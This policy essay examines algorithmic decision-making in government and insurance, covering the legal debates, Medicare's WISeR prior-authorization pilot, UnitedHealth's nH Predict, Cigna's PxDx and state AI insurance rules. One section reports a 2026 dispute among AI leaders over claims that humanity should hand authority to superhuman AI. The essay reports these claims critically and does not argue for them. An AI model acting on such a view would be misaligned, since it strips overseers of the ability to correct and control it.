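In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) conclude that machine learning can fit comfortably within existing law when American agencies use it responsibly to make rules and decide cases. They add that agencies should consider more than legality when deciding whether to use it.

One possible obstacle is the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may give power to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Coglianese argues that algorithms could even strengthen this requirement, because a model needs an objective stated in precise mathematical terms. It does, but the vendor may be the one who specifies that objective. Congress wrote "reasonable and necessary", and an insurer that translates those words into a precise target variable is making a choice that Congress did not make.

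Due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures, depends partly on the risk of error and the cost of reducing it, so a more accurate and cheaper system has an advantage. Agencies must also give reasons for their decisions. Coglianese compares an algorithm to a thermometer. An inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but does not have to explain how it works. Likewise, an agency could describe the kind of algorithm it uses and the algorithm's objective, and show that it performs at least as well as the previous process. Courts have usually deferred to agencies on such technical questions. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes, but not to their technical judgements.

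Calo and Citron (2021) raise a more basic objection in *The Automated Administrative State*. They argue that Congress gives agencies power because the world is complicated and agencies have the expertise, discretion and flexibility to deal with it. An agency that hands its decisions to software it does not understand gives up the qualities that justified its power.

Their main example comes from Arkansas. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm instead of nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The algorithm reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Some severely disabled people spent hours alone without food, medicine or access to a toilet. In court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked, and they and their partners admitted that they often lacked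 the expertise to detect its errors. A federal court ordered the state to stop using it.

The best reply is that using a tool well is also a form of expertise. Doctors at the Department of Veterans Affairs adopted a model that predicts which veterans are at high risk of suicide because, as one of the department's psychiatrists said, trained experts were "no good at it". Coglianese counts this as expert government, and patients seem unlikely to be better off with a worse prediction. Arkansas would fail his test too, since nobody there had shown that the algorithm worked. Calo and Citron do not want to ban automation either, and recommend that agencies choose tools that enhance their expertise. The two sides still disagree about how much an agency must understand. Checking that a model predicts accurately is enough when everyone agrees on what it should predict, but otherwise the agency also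 needs people who can recognise that the target was a choice and defend it.

This debate is about government. A private insurer's power comes mainly from contracts and state insurance law, so the nondelegation doctrine does little to restrain it, and the case for expert agencies does little to justify it.

### Objections that accuracy does not answer

Even if an automated system is perfectly accurate, its owner may not be entitled to use it on other people. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with accuracy, fairness or public acceptance.

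In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government that relies on algorithms to organise and limit how people take part in it. He argues that a public decision is legitimate only if both its procedure and its outcome are acceptable to the people it affects. Those people must be able to participate in the procedure and understand it. Complex algorithms make this harder, because even their operators may be unable to follow the reasoning. Danaher doubts that human review would solve the problem, since reviewers may not understand the system either. His worry resembles an old objection to rule by experts, that knowing more than other people does not give someone the right to govern them.

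One can reply that few people take part in or understand the decisions that humans make about them. Juries don't give reasons, and the patients whom EviCore refused had no say in its guidelines. People could also help set the criteria, which would matter more than being able to follow every calculation. The Dutch camera fine meets most of Danaher's requirements, because parliament debated the law and any driver can understand it. His objection is much stronger against a model that nobody can explain and whose aims a company chose in private.

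Seth Lazar, another philosopher, argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that power must be public, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine whether those in power are using it legitimately and with proper authority. Anyone who governs with an algorithm must therefore be able to explain it, and owes that explanation to the whole community. The explanation must cover more than why one person received a particular result.

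Coglianese's thermometer comparison, which suggests that a general account of a system and its accuracy is enough, works only because nobody disputes what temperature is. Optum's model predicted costs accurately, but patients had no explanation of why cost should determine who gets help. A company can give that explanation without tracing every connection in a neural network, so the duty Lazar describes is less demanding than it may first appear. Under that duty, however, the company can't claim trade secrecy over the model's target and threshold.

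Others argue for a right to a human decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The consent exception may weaken the right in insurance, because somebody who needs cover may not be free to refuse. Supporters of the right argue that a person can notice a circumstance the rule's author did not foresee, and that someone who faces a serious loss should be able to speak to a human who takes responsibility for it. Angelova and colleagues provide some support for the first point. The 10% of judges who outperformed the algorithm seem to have used relevant information it lacked, and they said they gave more weight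 to mental health, drug problems and money.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the legal scholar Aziz Huq, finds that none of these arguments justifies a general right to a human decision. Humans can also be inaccurate and biased, and may not give their real reasons. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. His argument is persuasive where accuracy is the main concern. In the bail study, a right to the personal judgement of the other 90% of judges would have left most defendants no better off.

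It is less persuasive about people's need to be heard. Coglianese, who favours automation, warns that an automated state could lack human empathy, and wants people to keep opportunities to speak to an official who acknowledges their situation. That official need not decide the case. An agency could let software settle routine claims and employ people to explain the results, gather missing facts and reopen cases. Whether these staff can change an outcome depends on their time and authority.

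### The AI companies' dispute over handing over decisions

In November 2026 leaders of AI companies argued publicly about a larger kind of delegation, to future systems far more intelligent than people. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They said some employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. The reasoning is that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare handing over control to driving less once self-driving cars are safer.

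Mills linked this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither Wang nor Altman named Anthropic. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the expectation of a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

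Amodei rejected the account the same day. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), he opposes handing governance to AI but thinks that giving AI more autonomy is clearly desirable in many cases of driving, drug design or programming. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Anthropic said that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

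All three executives say they oppose letting AI govern society. Amodei's distinction is useful, but decisions in healthcare, insurance and policing often fall on both sides of it. Reading a scan is a task, but refusing treatment or detaining a suspect exercises power over someone, even when the work is processing thousands of similar files. The argument from self-driving cars also depends on an agreed measure of success, such as fewer deaths, and many decisions in these fields have no such measure.

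### Which decisions are easier to delegate?

Delegation is easiest to defend when people agree on what a correct decision is and can later find out whether the software made one. Breast screening comes close to meeting both conditions, because biopsies and later diagnoses reveal many of the errors. Delegating decisions about medical necessity is harder to defend because experts can disagree about the right answer, as cardiologists did in Little John Cupp's case. Bail decisions are harder still, because no one can observe what a jailed person would have done if released.

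The prediction must also help someone make the decision. A model that predicts which patients will become ill is of little use if the available treatment does not help them, so a hospital may do better to predict who will benefit from treatment. Similarly, a model that predicts crime is of little use unless the police can act to reduce it.

Whether to delegate a decision depends largely on who bears the harm of a mistake and whether anyone can undo it. An agency can refund a mistaken traffic fine, but nobody can give back a month in jail or the time a patient lost waiting for cancer treatment. This favours software that may approve a request but not refuse it, because its direct errors then cost the insurer money rather than harm the patient. Even so, EviCore's threshold shows that a company can use approval software to control how many people face a possible refusal.

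Software is a poor substitute for human judgment when the data lack the decisive facts. It can compare a claim with a list of covered procedures, but the data may not include the fact that a patient has nobody at home to help after an operation. People also have a stronger right to an explanation and a hearing when they cannot go elsewhere. A defendant cannot choose another court, whereas some patients can get a second opinion or change insurers.

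The decision to stop someone has many of the features that count against delegation. Officers rarely learn what the people they did not stop were doing, so police records give a poor picture of mistaken decisions. A person who is stopped loses some liberty before any appeal is possible. An innocent explanation may also be obvious to an officer on the street but missing from the database.

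## Who sets the rules when AI reviews requests for medical care?

Traditional Medicare has always refused to pay for some treatments, but it rarely made doctors ask permission first. It required this permission, called prior authorization, only for a short list of services, such as implanted spinal stimulators and recurring ambulance rides (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). For everything else, a doctor treated the patient and then sent a claim to a Medicare Administrative Contractor, one of the private insurers that process Medicare's bills in each region.

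In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot extends prior authorization to 13 more kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain and some knee surgery for arthritis. Technology companies review the requests with the help of AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cites an estimate that the pilot could affect up to 6.4 million people.

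Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for an injection in his spine. On a trip in February, he learned that he now needed approval. He went back about a month later for the injection. The two round trips took ten hours of driving. His clinic then wanted him to come a third time, as he put it, "just to fill out a piece of paper", and he has not gone.

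### How CMS created WISeR

CMS announced WISeR on July 1, 2025, in *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), a five-page notice in the government's official journal. Congress never voted to create it. CMS's authority came from a section of the Social Security Act, added by the Affordable Care Act, that lets the health secretary test new ways of paying for care that reduce spending while preserving or improving quality. The secretary may also waive other parts of Medicare law when a test requires it.

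CMS used this power to waive provisions that limited its use of prior authorization, as well as any that could be read as restricting who carries it out. The second waiver allowed the technology companies to do the reviews. An observer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* said the CMS branch in charge can waive "almost any provision of the Medicare statute" and, under certain conditions, extend its tests to more of the country.

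CMS also chose the treatments. It looked for services with a record of fraud or low value, services that already needed approval under private Medicare plans, and opportunities to save money. It left out care given only to hospital inpatients and care that would be dangerous to delay. CMS can add treatments later. An internal planning document from June 2025, obtained by EFF, mentions cancer treatment, MRI scans, air ambulances and drugs that have no public coverage criteria.

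For now, all the treatments have public criteria. CMS writes the national coverage determinations, and the regional contractors write local ones. WISeR did not change them, so a vendor's reviewers must apply the same text that a contractor's reviewers applied before.

The vendor's software adds another set of criteria because the vendor decides, subject to CMS audits, what evidence in a patient's file is enough for an automatic approval. The public cannot see these criteria. EFF sued CMS in March 2026 and has obtained contracts, audit procedures and the companies' applications, but it reports that little is known about how the algorithms work or what data the companies trained them on.

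### Three routes to the same reviewer

A doctor who plans one of the selected treatments has three options. The first is to send a request and the patient's records directly to the vendor. If the vendor approves, Medicare will generally pay the later claim. If it refuses, the contractor must deny any claim for that treatment.

The second option is to send the request to the contractor, which forwards it to the vendor. The third is to treat the patient without requesting authorization, in which case the contractor flags the claim and the vendor reviews the records before Medicare pays. CMS describes prior authorization under WISeR as voluntary, but doctors can choose only whether the vendor's review happens before or after treatment.

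A doctor whose request fails can resubmit it as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with one of the vendor's clinicians. A formal appeal can begin only after the contractor denies a claim, and there is no claim until the patient has received the treatment. Before providing it, the doctor has to warn the patient in writing that Medicare will probably not pay. In practice, a patient who cannot risk the bill therefore has no way to appeal.

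### What a refusal is worth to the vendor

CMS pays the ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews, but it pays WISeR vendors a share of the money that Medicare does not spend. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) gives the formula. CMS counts the requests that did not lead to a paid claim and multiplies that number by the average payment for such claims in the region over the previous 12 months. It then deducts the proportion that the contractors used to refuse and gives the vendor a percentage of the rest, which EFF puts at up to 20%.

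Suppose Medicare has been paying an average of $5,000 for a procedure, and its contractors used to refuse 3% of claims for it. Each refusal that stands then counts as a saving of $4,850. A vendor that gets 20% of the savings earns $970 for that refusal and nothing for an approval.

CMS built several protections into the formula. It pays a vendor once for a series of refusals to the same patient within 120 days, however many times the doctor resubmits. If a later review approves the request, the vendor gets nothing for the earlier refusal, and if the patient or doctor wins an appeal, CMS takes the payment back. CMS also reduces payments to vendors with poor quality scores, which depend on speed, audits of accuracy and surveys of doctors and patients. It can withhold payment altogether or remove a vendor from the pilot.

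These protections are weaker than they look. A vendor that has to give back the $970 is no worse off than if it had approved the request, apart from the cost of the extra reviews and any effect on its score. It can therefore earn money from a doubtful refusal if nobody challenges it, and loses little if somebody does. EFF found in CMS's reporting guide that a low score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%, so the vendor in the example would still earn at least $873. The threat of removal is more serious, but CMS would have to find another company to do the work.

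### The first three months

Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026), from a research group at Georgetown University, gives January 15 as WISeR's effective starting date, two weeks late because of technical problems. About a month before the launch, the Ohio vendor, Innovaccer, had warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. CMS refused to postpone, and Innovaccer said it would approve every request until the software was ready, since "auto-affirming is the only path available". Under that plan, the published criteria would temporarily have no effect on decisions in Ohio.

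Between January and March, CMS sent warning letters or demands for information to four of the six vendors. EFF's lawsuit made the letters public in October, and Hanson describes them and the replies.

| Vendor | CMS's complaint | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days; the limit was three days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had dealt with most of the causes |
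| Zyter (Arizona) | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start; said clinical review was unaffected and that it had met deadlines since February 28 |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Its online portal, due on January 5, was still not working after an extension to February 5 | None released |
| Virtix Health (Washington) | Some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of denials raised questions | None released |

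CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments. It later ordered Virtix to produce a corrective action plan because the company had missed its deadlines, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) reported that Virtix acknowledged procedural problems.

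The public still doesn't have denial rates for every vendor. When Think Global Health requested the rates for its article *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, the vendors for Oklahoma and Texas both referred it to CMS. The records EFF obtained show that two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved.

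In Texas, Cohere Health approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a doctor had reviewed the rest. The doctors approved 22 of every 38 requests that did not pass the first stage, which is some evidence that the human review is real and that the first stage delays many patients who qualify. The final approval rate is lower than in private Medicare plans, where it often exceeds 90%. But CMS picked these treatments because it suspected overuse, so if it picked well, more refusals would be expected. The rate alone is not enough to tell how many of the refusals were correct.

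The evidence of delay is stronger. Vendors are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but EFF found one request that had waited 83 days. The *WISeR Snapshot Report* from Senator Maria Cantwell's office published the results of an April survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association. Procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. The hospitals have a financial interest in the outcome and Cantwell, a Democrat, opposes the pilot, but CMS's own letters describe similar backlogs.

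Doctors in Ohio told CMS that patients were crying in pain while they waited for an answer. These comments came from people who chose to fill in a feedback form, so they cannot show how common such cases were. Hanson points out that the letters also do not show how individual patients fared or whether anyone lost care they needed. CMS has postponed the review of two treatments, including deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease.

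### CMS's defence

CMS's argument starts from waste, which makes up about a quarter of American health spending, according to estimates the agency cites. Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they earn more by doing more. An advisory body to Congress estimated that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Unnecessary care can also injure people. CMS cites a study estimating that treatment by providers the government later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 early deaths.

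The agency can also cite results from earlier programs. Medicare began requiring prior authorization for some outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and botulinum injections. Between late 2019 and late 2023, its half-yearly spending on them fell by almost a third, from $51 million to $35 million. An evaluation of prior authorization for repeated ambulance trips found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

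Under CMS's main rule on AI, software may approve a request without a human, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Jeremy Friese, who runs Humata Health, the Oklahoma vendor, also said in HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) that a specialised clinician "always, always, always" makes the final call. Automatic approval could help patients a good deal. When Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts tried an AI tool for hip and knee procedures, the tool could process 88% of requests immediately.

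In *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, Yaver (2026) finds it ironic that CMS announced WISeR within days of celebrating private insurers' pledge to cut back on prior authorization. CMS spokesman Alexx Pons told KFF Health News that both efforts "serve the same goal of protecting patients and Medicare dollars".

CMS has a good case for requiring approval for some treatments, but much less evidence for WISeR's new features. Regional contractors did the reviewing in the earlier programmes and had no share in the savings. CMS itself calls the evidence on AI in this work "nascent". The clinician's review is a real safeguard, but the same company employs the clinician, supplies the software's assessment and earns money from the refusal. CMS could have paid vendors a fixed fee per case, to test whether AI review helps without giving them a financial reason to refuse requests.

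### Why the notice was a rule

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, a federal agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress before it takes effect. The agency must also send it to the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. For a limited time, Congress can then use a fast procedure to strike the rule down. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, did not submit the WISeR notice because it considered the notice guidance. Four Democratic senators asked GAO whether the department was right.

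GAO decided on May 12, 2026, that the CMS notice was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and explained why in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). The Act uses the Administrative Procedure Act's definition of a rule, which is an agency's statement about the future that carries out, interprets or lays down law or policy, or describes the agency's procedures. The notice meets each part of this definition because CMS published it, it concerned claims from 2026 onwards, and it created new requirements for doctors and a new way of paying reviewers. A document that meets the definition is a rule even if the agency calls it guidance.

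GAO quickly dismissed two of the Act's three exceptions. The notice covered every provider of the selected treatments in six states, not specific named parties, and it did not concern internal staffing. The dispute was over the third exception, which covers procedural rules that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of people outside the agency.

The department argued that WISeR was voluntary and left Medicare's criteria unchanged. GAO replied that only the vendors had volunteered. Doctors had to either request approval or submit to a review before payment, which had previously applied to only a small number of claims. GAO also found that a change of procedure that could alter the outcome can affect people's rights, even if the criteria stay the same. The contractors still issue the denials, but they must follow the vendor's decision, so the notice "effectively transfers decision-making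 authority" to the vendors. GAO relied partly on a 1982 case in which a federal appeals court found that Medicare had substantially affected home health agencies' rights by making them submit claims to intermediaries instead of the health secretary. WISeR went further, since the new decision-makers also use new technology and earn more when Medicare pays less.

This reasoning addresses CMS's claim that it changed nothing important because the coverage criteria are the same. GAO treated the choice of who applies the criteria, how they apply them and how they are rewarded as a policy decision that Congress was entitled to see. Mulligan and Bamberger make a similar argument about procurement.

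GAO said in its decision that it was unclear how WISeR would affect coverage decisions in practice. It based its conclusion on the effects the pilot could have, because an agency has to submit a rule before anyone knows the results. GAO did not examine whether the vendors' software is accurate or whether CMS was entitled to waive the statutory limits. The decision did not suspend the pilot, but it let opponents in Congress use the fast procedure.

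### What Congress did next

On May 20, Democrats introduced resolutions to repeal WISeR. The fast procedure protected the Senate resolution from a filibuster, which a minority can use to block most bills, but repeal still needed a majority in both chambers and the president's signature. On July 16 the Senate voted 46 to 50, along party lines, against taking up the resolution, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026).

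The politics of the pilot are more complicated than that vote suggests. A House committee had adopted an amendment to withhold money from WISeR for 2026, but the final law left it out. In June 2026 the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved another bill that would bar federal spending on WISeR or anything similar in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that let the pilot continue. Opponents will soon have another chance to block the pilot, because the temporary law expires on December 11, 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3.

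Congress could end the WISeR pilot with one sentence in a spending bill, which makes it by far the most powerful of the bodies that could change the rules. But it has less control over the details. In June 2026, Democratic lawmakers were still asking CMS for data on how the pilot worked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Democrats Press Oz for Transparency on AI Medicare Denials* (2026).

### Private Medicare plans and nH Predict

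CMS took the idea for WISeR from private insurers. It cites a 2025 survey of health insurers in 16 states, in which 92% were using AI, planning to use it or planning to explore it, and 83% were working with outside companies to do so.

CMS regulations set the main limits on Medicare Advantage plans. Plans must publish any internal criteria they use, and a physician or other suitable professional must review each refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it. Another CMS rule sets deadlines for decisions and requires plans to publish figures on their prior authorization. CMS can change these rules through the regulatory process, and insurers can change their internal criteria within CMS's limits.

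Plans do not always follow the rules. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 13% of the refused requests it examined had met Medicare's rules. Pain News Network's *Medicare Pilot Program Will Use AI* also cites Center for Medicare Advocacy figures showing that in 2023 patients or doctors appealed about 12% of refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. This success rate suggests that many people with good cases never appealed, although most of the unchallenged refusals may have been correct, since people tend to appeal when they have a strong case. According to Medical Economics (2026), a bill to make the plans report their denial rates to the federal government won a unanimous vote in July 2026 but had not yet become law.

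The dispute over nH Predict, UnitedHealth's tool for forecasting how long patients will need care after leaving hospital, shows how a second criterion for coverage can develop alongside the official one. Medicare's coverage of a nursing home stay depends on whether the patient still needs skilled care. The tool estimates how long a patient will stay by comparing them with earlier patients. In a class action filed in 2023, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, families allege that the company used this forecast to override doctors and end payment for people who still needed care. UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps staff plan care, and that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria.

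In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota, John Tunheim, dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the breach-of-contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could consider, without interpreting Medicare's rules, whether the company had kept its promise. Breach of contract is a narrow basis for controlling an algorithm, because an insurer could word its next plan documents differently.

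The company that developed nH Predict set the tool's forecasts, and only its owner could change them. Patients could not inspect the proprietary model. The lawsuit may reveal some of how it works. Artificer Health's blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* mentions a deadline of April 29, 2026, for UnitedHealth to hand over tens of thousands of documents about the tool. But documents that a company gives its opponents in a lawsuit do not automatically become public. CMS's rule against ending care based on a forecast alone protects current patients more directly, provided someone checks that insurers obey it.

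### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna's PxDx program, which is much simpler than nH Predict, checks claims against a list of accepted procedures for each diagnosis. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors used it to refuse more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. No doctor can read a patient's file in that time, so Cigna was in effect refusing claims based on the list alone.

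Cigna wrote the list and could extend it. When it considered adding a test of the nervous system, it estimated the savings and predicted that only about 5% of patients would appeal. The company says PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that it applies public coverage policies. Both points may be true, but whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference to a patient with an unpaid bill, and a public policy is of limited help if nobody compares it with the patient's circumstances before refusing the claim.

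The case shows the risk of relying on clinician review alone, as CMS largely does under WISeR. Cigna's refusals all had a doctor's name on them. A rule that requires a human decision needs to specify what the reviewer must read, and someone has to check how long they spend reading it.

### State laws that require a clinician's decision

California tried to write such a rule in SB 1120, a law that took effect in January 2025. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An insurer's software may not rely solely on data about groups of people, a restriction aimed at tools that work like nH Predict. State regulators may inspect the software.

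The legislature specified who decides and what information that person must consider, but left the medical criteria to insurers and the existing law on medical necessity. Regulators can examine the software, while patients see only what the insurer discloses about its use. Signing refusals at Cigna's pace would be hard to reconcile with the duty to consider each patient's history. But SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review, so a regulator would have to look at the insurer's records to find the problem.

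State laws also cover only part of the population. They do not govern traditional Medicare, and federal law largely keeps states from regulating Medicare Advantage or the health plans that big employers fund themselves. Texas and Arizona, two of the WISeR states, passed laws in 2025 that restrict insurers' use of automated refusals. A Texan with an ordinary commercial policy can therefore rely on a rule that only the state legislature can repeal. A Texan on traditional Medicare also has a right to a clinician's review, but that right comes from the terms CMS set for its vendors.

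## Who sets the rules when AI prices or refuses insurance?

An insurer decides whether to sell someone a policy, a step called underwriting, and what to charge for it. Both decisions come before medical coverage review, which affects people who already have a policy. In the United States, state officials make most of the rules for underwriting and pricing, often from texts drafted by a private association they all belong to.

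### How a model sets a price

Pricing starts with expected cost. If 5% of drivers make a claim each year and the average claim costs $10,000, the insurer expects to pay $500 per driver. It then adjusts that figure for each customer, usually with a generalised linear model (GLM), a statistical method that estimates how facts such as age relate to claims. The common version multiplies a base cost by a factor for each fact:

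expected cost = base cost × age factor × mileage factor × ...

If the factor is 1.6 for being under 25 and 0.9 for low mileage, a young driver who drives little has an expected cost of $500 × 1.6 × 0.9, or $720. The insurer adds its expenses and profit to get the premium. A regulator can read every factor in this kind of model.

Underwriting models work similarly, except that a threshold turns the estimate into an approval, a refusal or a referral to a person. Life insurers also buy outside data, such as credit information, which lets them approve some applicants without a medical examination.

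### Why insurers may discriminate by risk

An insurer that charges everyone the same price may lose its low-risk customers to a cheaper competitor. Its average costs then rise, so it must raise its price. State laws therefore let insurers charge by risk, but generally prohibit rates that are excessive, inadequate or "unfairly discriminatory". Unfair discrimination has traditionally meant charging different prices to people with the same expected cost. Under that definition, a price difference is fair if claims data support it, even if one racial group pays most of the extra.

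Lawmakers have nevertheless banned some traits that do predict claims. In 1881 the insurer Prudential cut life insurance benefits for Black policyholders by a third, citing their higher death rates. Massachusetts outlawed such differences three years later. Federal law now stops health insurers from charging sick people more or using genetic information, though life insurers may still ask about health. In 2011 the EU's highest court ended the use of sex in insurance pricing, and in 2019 Dave Jones, then California's elected insurance commissioner, banned it for car insurance there. These bans reflect a judgement that people should not pay more because of certain traits, even if those traits predict claims. Actuarial data cannot show which traits those should be.

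### State commissioners and their association

Congress left most insurance regulation to the states in 1945. Legislatures write the general standards, and a commissioner in each state applies them by reviewing rates, examining insurers and issuing regulations. Voters elect the commissioner in 11 states, and most other states appoint one. California voters made the post an elected one in 1988, through a ballot measure that also made driving record, mileage and driving experience the main factors in car insurance prices.

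The commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a private association of public officials. It writes model laws, regulations and bulletins, which have no force until a state adopts them. In December 2023 it adopted a model bulletin on AI, which states that existing insurance law covers decisions that AI makes or supports (NAIC, 2023). Sullivan & Cromwell's *NAIC Model Bulletin on Use of AI by Insurers* describes the bulletin's standards as principles-based. The standards cover the practices regulators expect and the information they may request, but set no limit on errors or on differences between groups. Day Pitney's *NAIC Adopts Revised Model Bulletin on AI* (2023) notes that insurers also remain responsible for systems they buy.

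The commissioners kept the word "bias" in the bulletin despite objections from trade groups. According to AM Best's *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving ‘Bias’ in Text* (2023), the groups argued that the word did not meet the legal standard the industry uses. A price can be biased in the everyday sense, by falling more heavily on one group, without being unfairly discriminatory in the traditional legal sense.

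A commissioner can issue a bulletin without a legislative vote because it interprets existing law. About half the states had adopted the model bulletin by 2025, so a text drafted in an association became official guidance across much of the country with little involvement from legislators. States can also add requirements, as the Connecticut Insurance Department did in *Bulletin MC 25*, which requires insurers based in the state to complete an AI certification.

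### What examiners ask

The association wrote a questionnaire to help examiners check what insurers do. It was first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and is now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Twelve states, including California, Colorado, Connecticut and Florida, began piloting it in March 2026. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* notes that the document is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. The fifth draft, which NAIC (2026) prepared for a late-August meeting, has four parts.

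| Part | What the insurer reports |
|---|---|
| A | How many AI systems it uses in each area, and how many models directly affect consumers or have a material financial impact |
| B | How it governs AI, including its testing, its vendors and complaints from consumers |
| C | Details of its high-risk models, such as their limitations, the date of the last test and any action regulators have taken over them |
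| D | The data its models use, which may include driving behaviour, income, social media and voice analysis |

The draft counts generalized linear models (GLMs) as machine learning and warns that they can also cause unfair discrimination. If the draft excluded them, an insurer could report that it used no AI while using a GLM to set all its prices, much as Cigna said that PxDx was not AI.

The insurer sets the criteria for which models are high-risk. Examiners with enough time and expertise can challenge a classification that suits the insurer, because they can ask for its risk assessment and a full list of its models. They may also shorten or change the questionnaire. They keep the answers confidential, so a customer who suspects they were overcharged because of a model will learn nothing directly from the questionnaire.

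The pilot was due to run through September. The working group planned to release the fifth draft and then a sixth for public comment, and to consider a final version for adoption at the association's fall meeting.

### Colorado's attempt to measure discrimination

Colorado decided that insurers should test their results as well as describe their procedures. The governor signed the law, SB 21-169, in July 2021. It covers outside consumer data and the models that use it, and applies to practices from marketing to claims. The protected traits include race, religion, sex, sexual orientation and disability (Colorado Division of Insurance slides, 2023).

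Under the law, a model discriminates unfairly if its data correlate with a protected trait, its use produces a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait, and the outcome exceeds the "reasonable correlation" to the underlying insurance practice, including losses. The last condition lets insurers keep differences in outcomes that risk explains. The legislature did not say how much correlation is reasonable. According to Mayer Brown, lawmakers left the detailed rules to the commissioner, an appointed official who must consult interested parties and consider whether the rules would threaten insurers' solvency.

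According to Milliman, Colorado's insurance commissioner regulated one type of insurance at a time, starting with life insurance. A governance regulation for life insurers took effect on November 14, 2023. According to ThinkAdvisor (2023), it prohibits them from using outside data and technology in ways that could lead to unfair racial discrimination. Colorado extended the regulation to car insurers and health plans in October 2025. A 2023 draft from the Colorado Division of Insurance would also have required life insurers to run statistical tests.

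To run those tests, an insurer needs to know applicants' race, which life insurers generally don't ask for. Under the draft, they would have to estimate it using Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's first name, surname and address. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone is either Black or White, and that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black. The applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people as among White people, and a Black person is three times as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The method multiplies these figures, giving 0.4 × 2 × 3 = 2.4 for Black and 0.6 × 1 × 1 = 0.6 for White. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 2.4 ÷ (2.4 + 0.6), or 80%. This assumes that, within each racial group, people's names do not depend on where they live.

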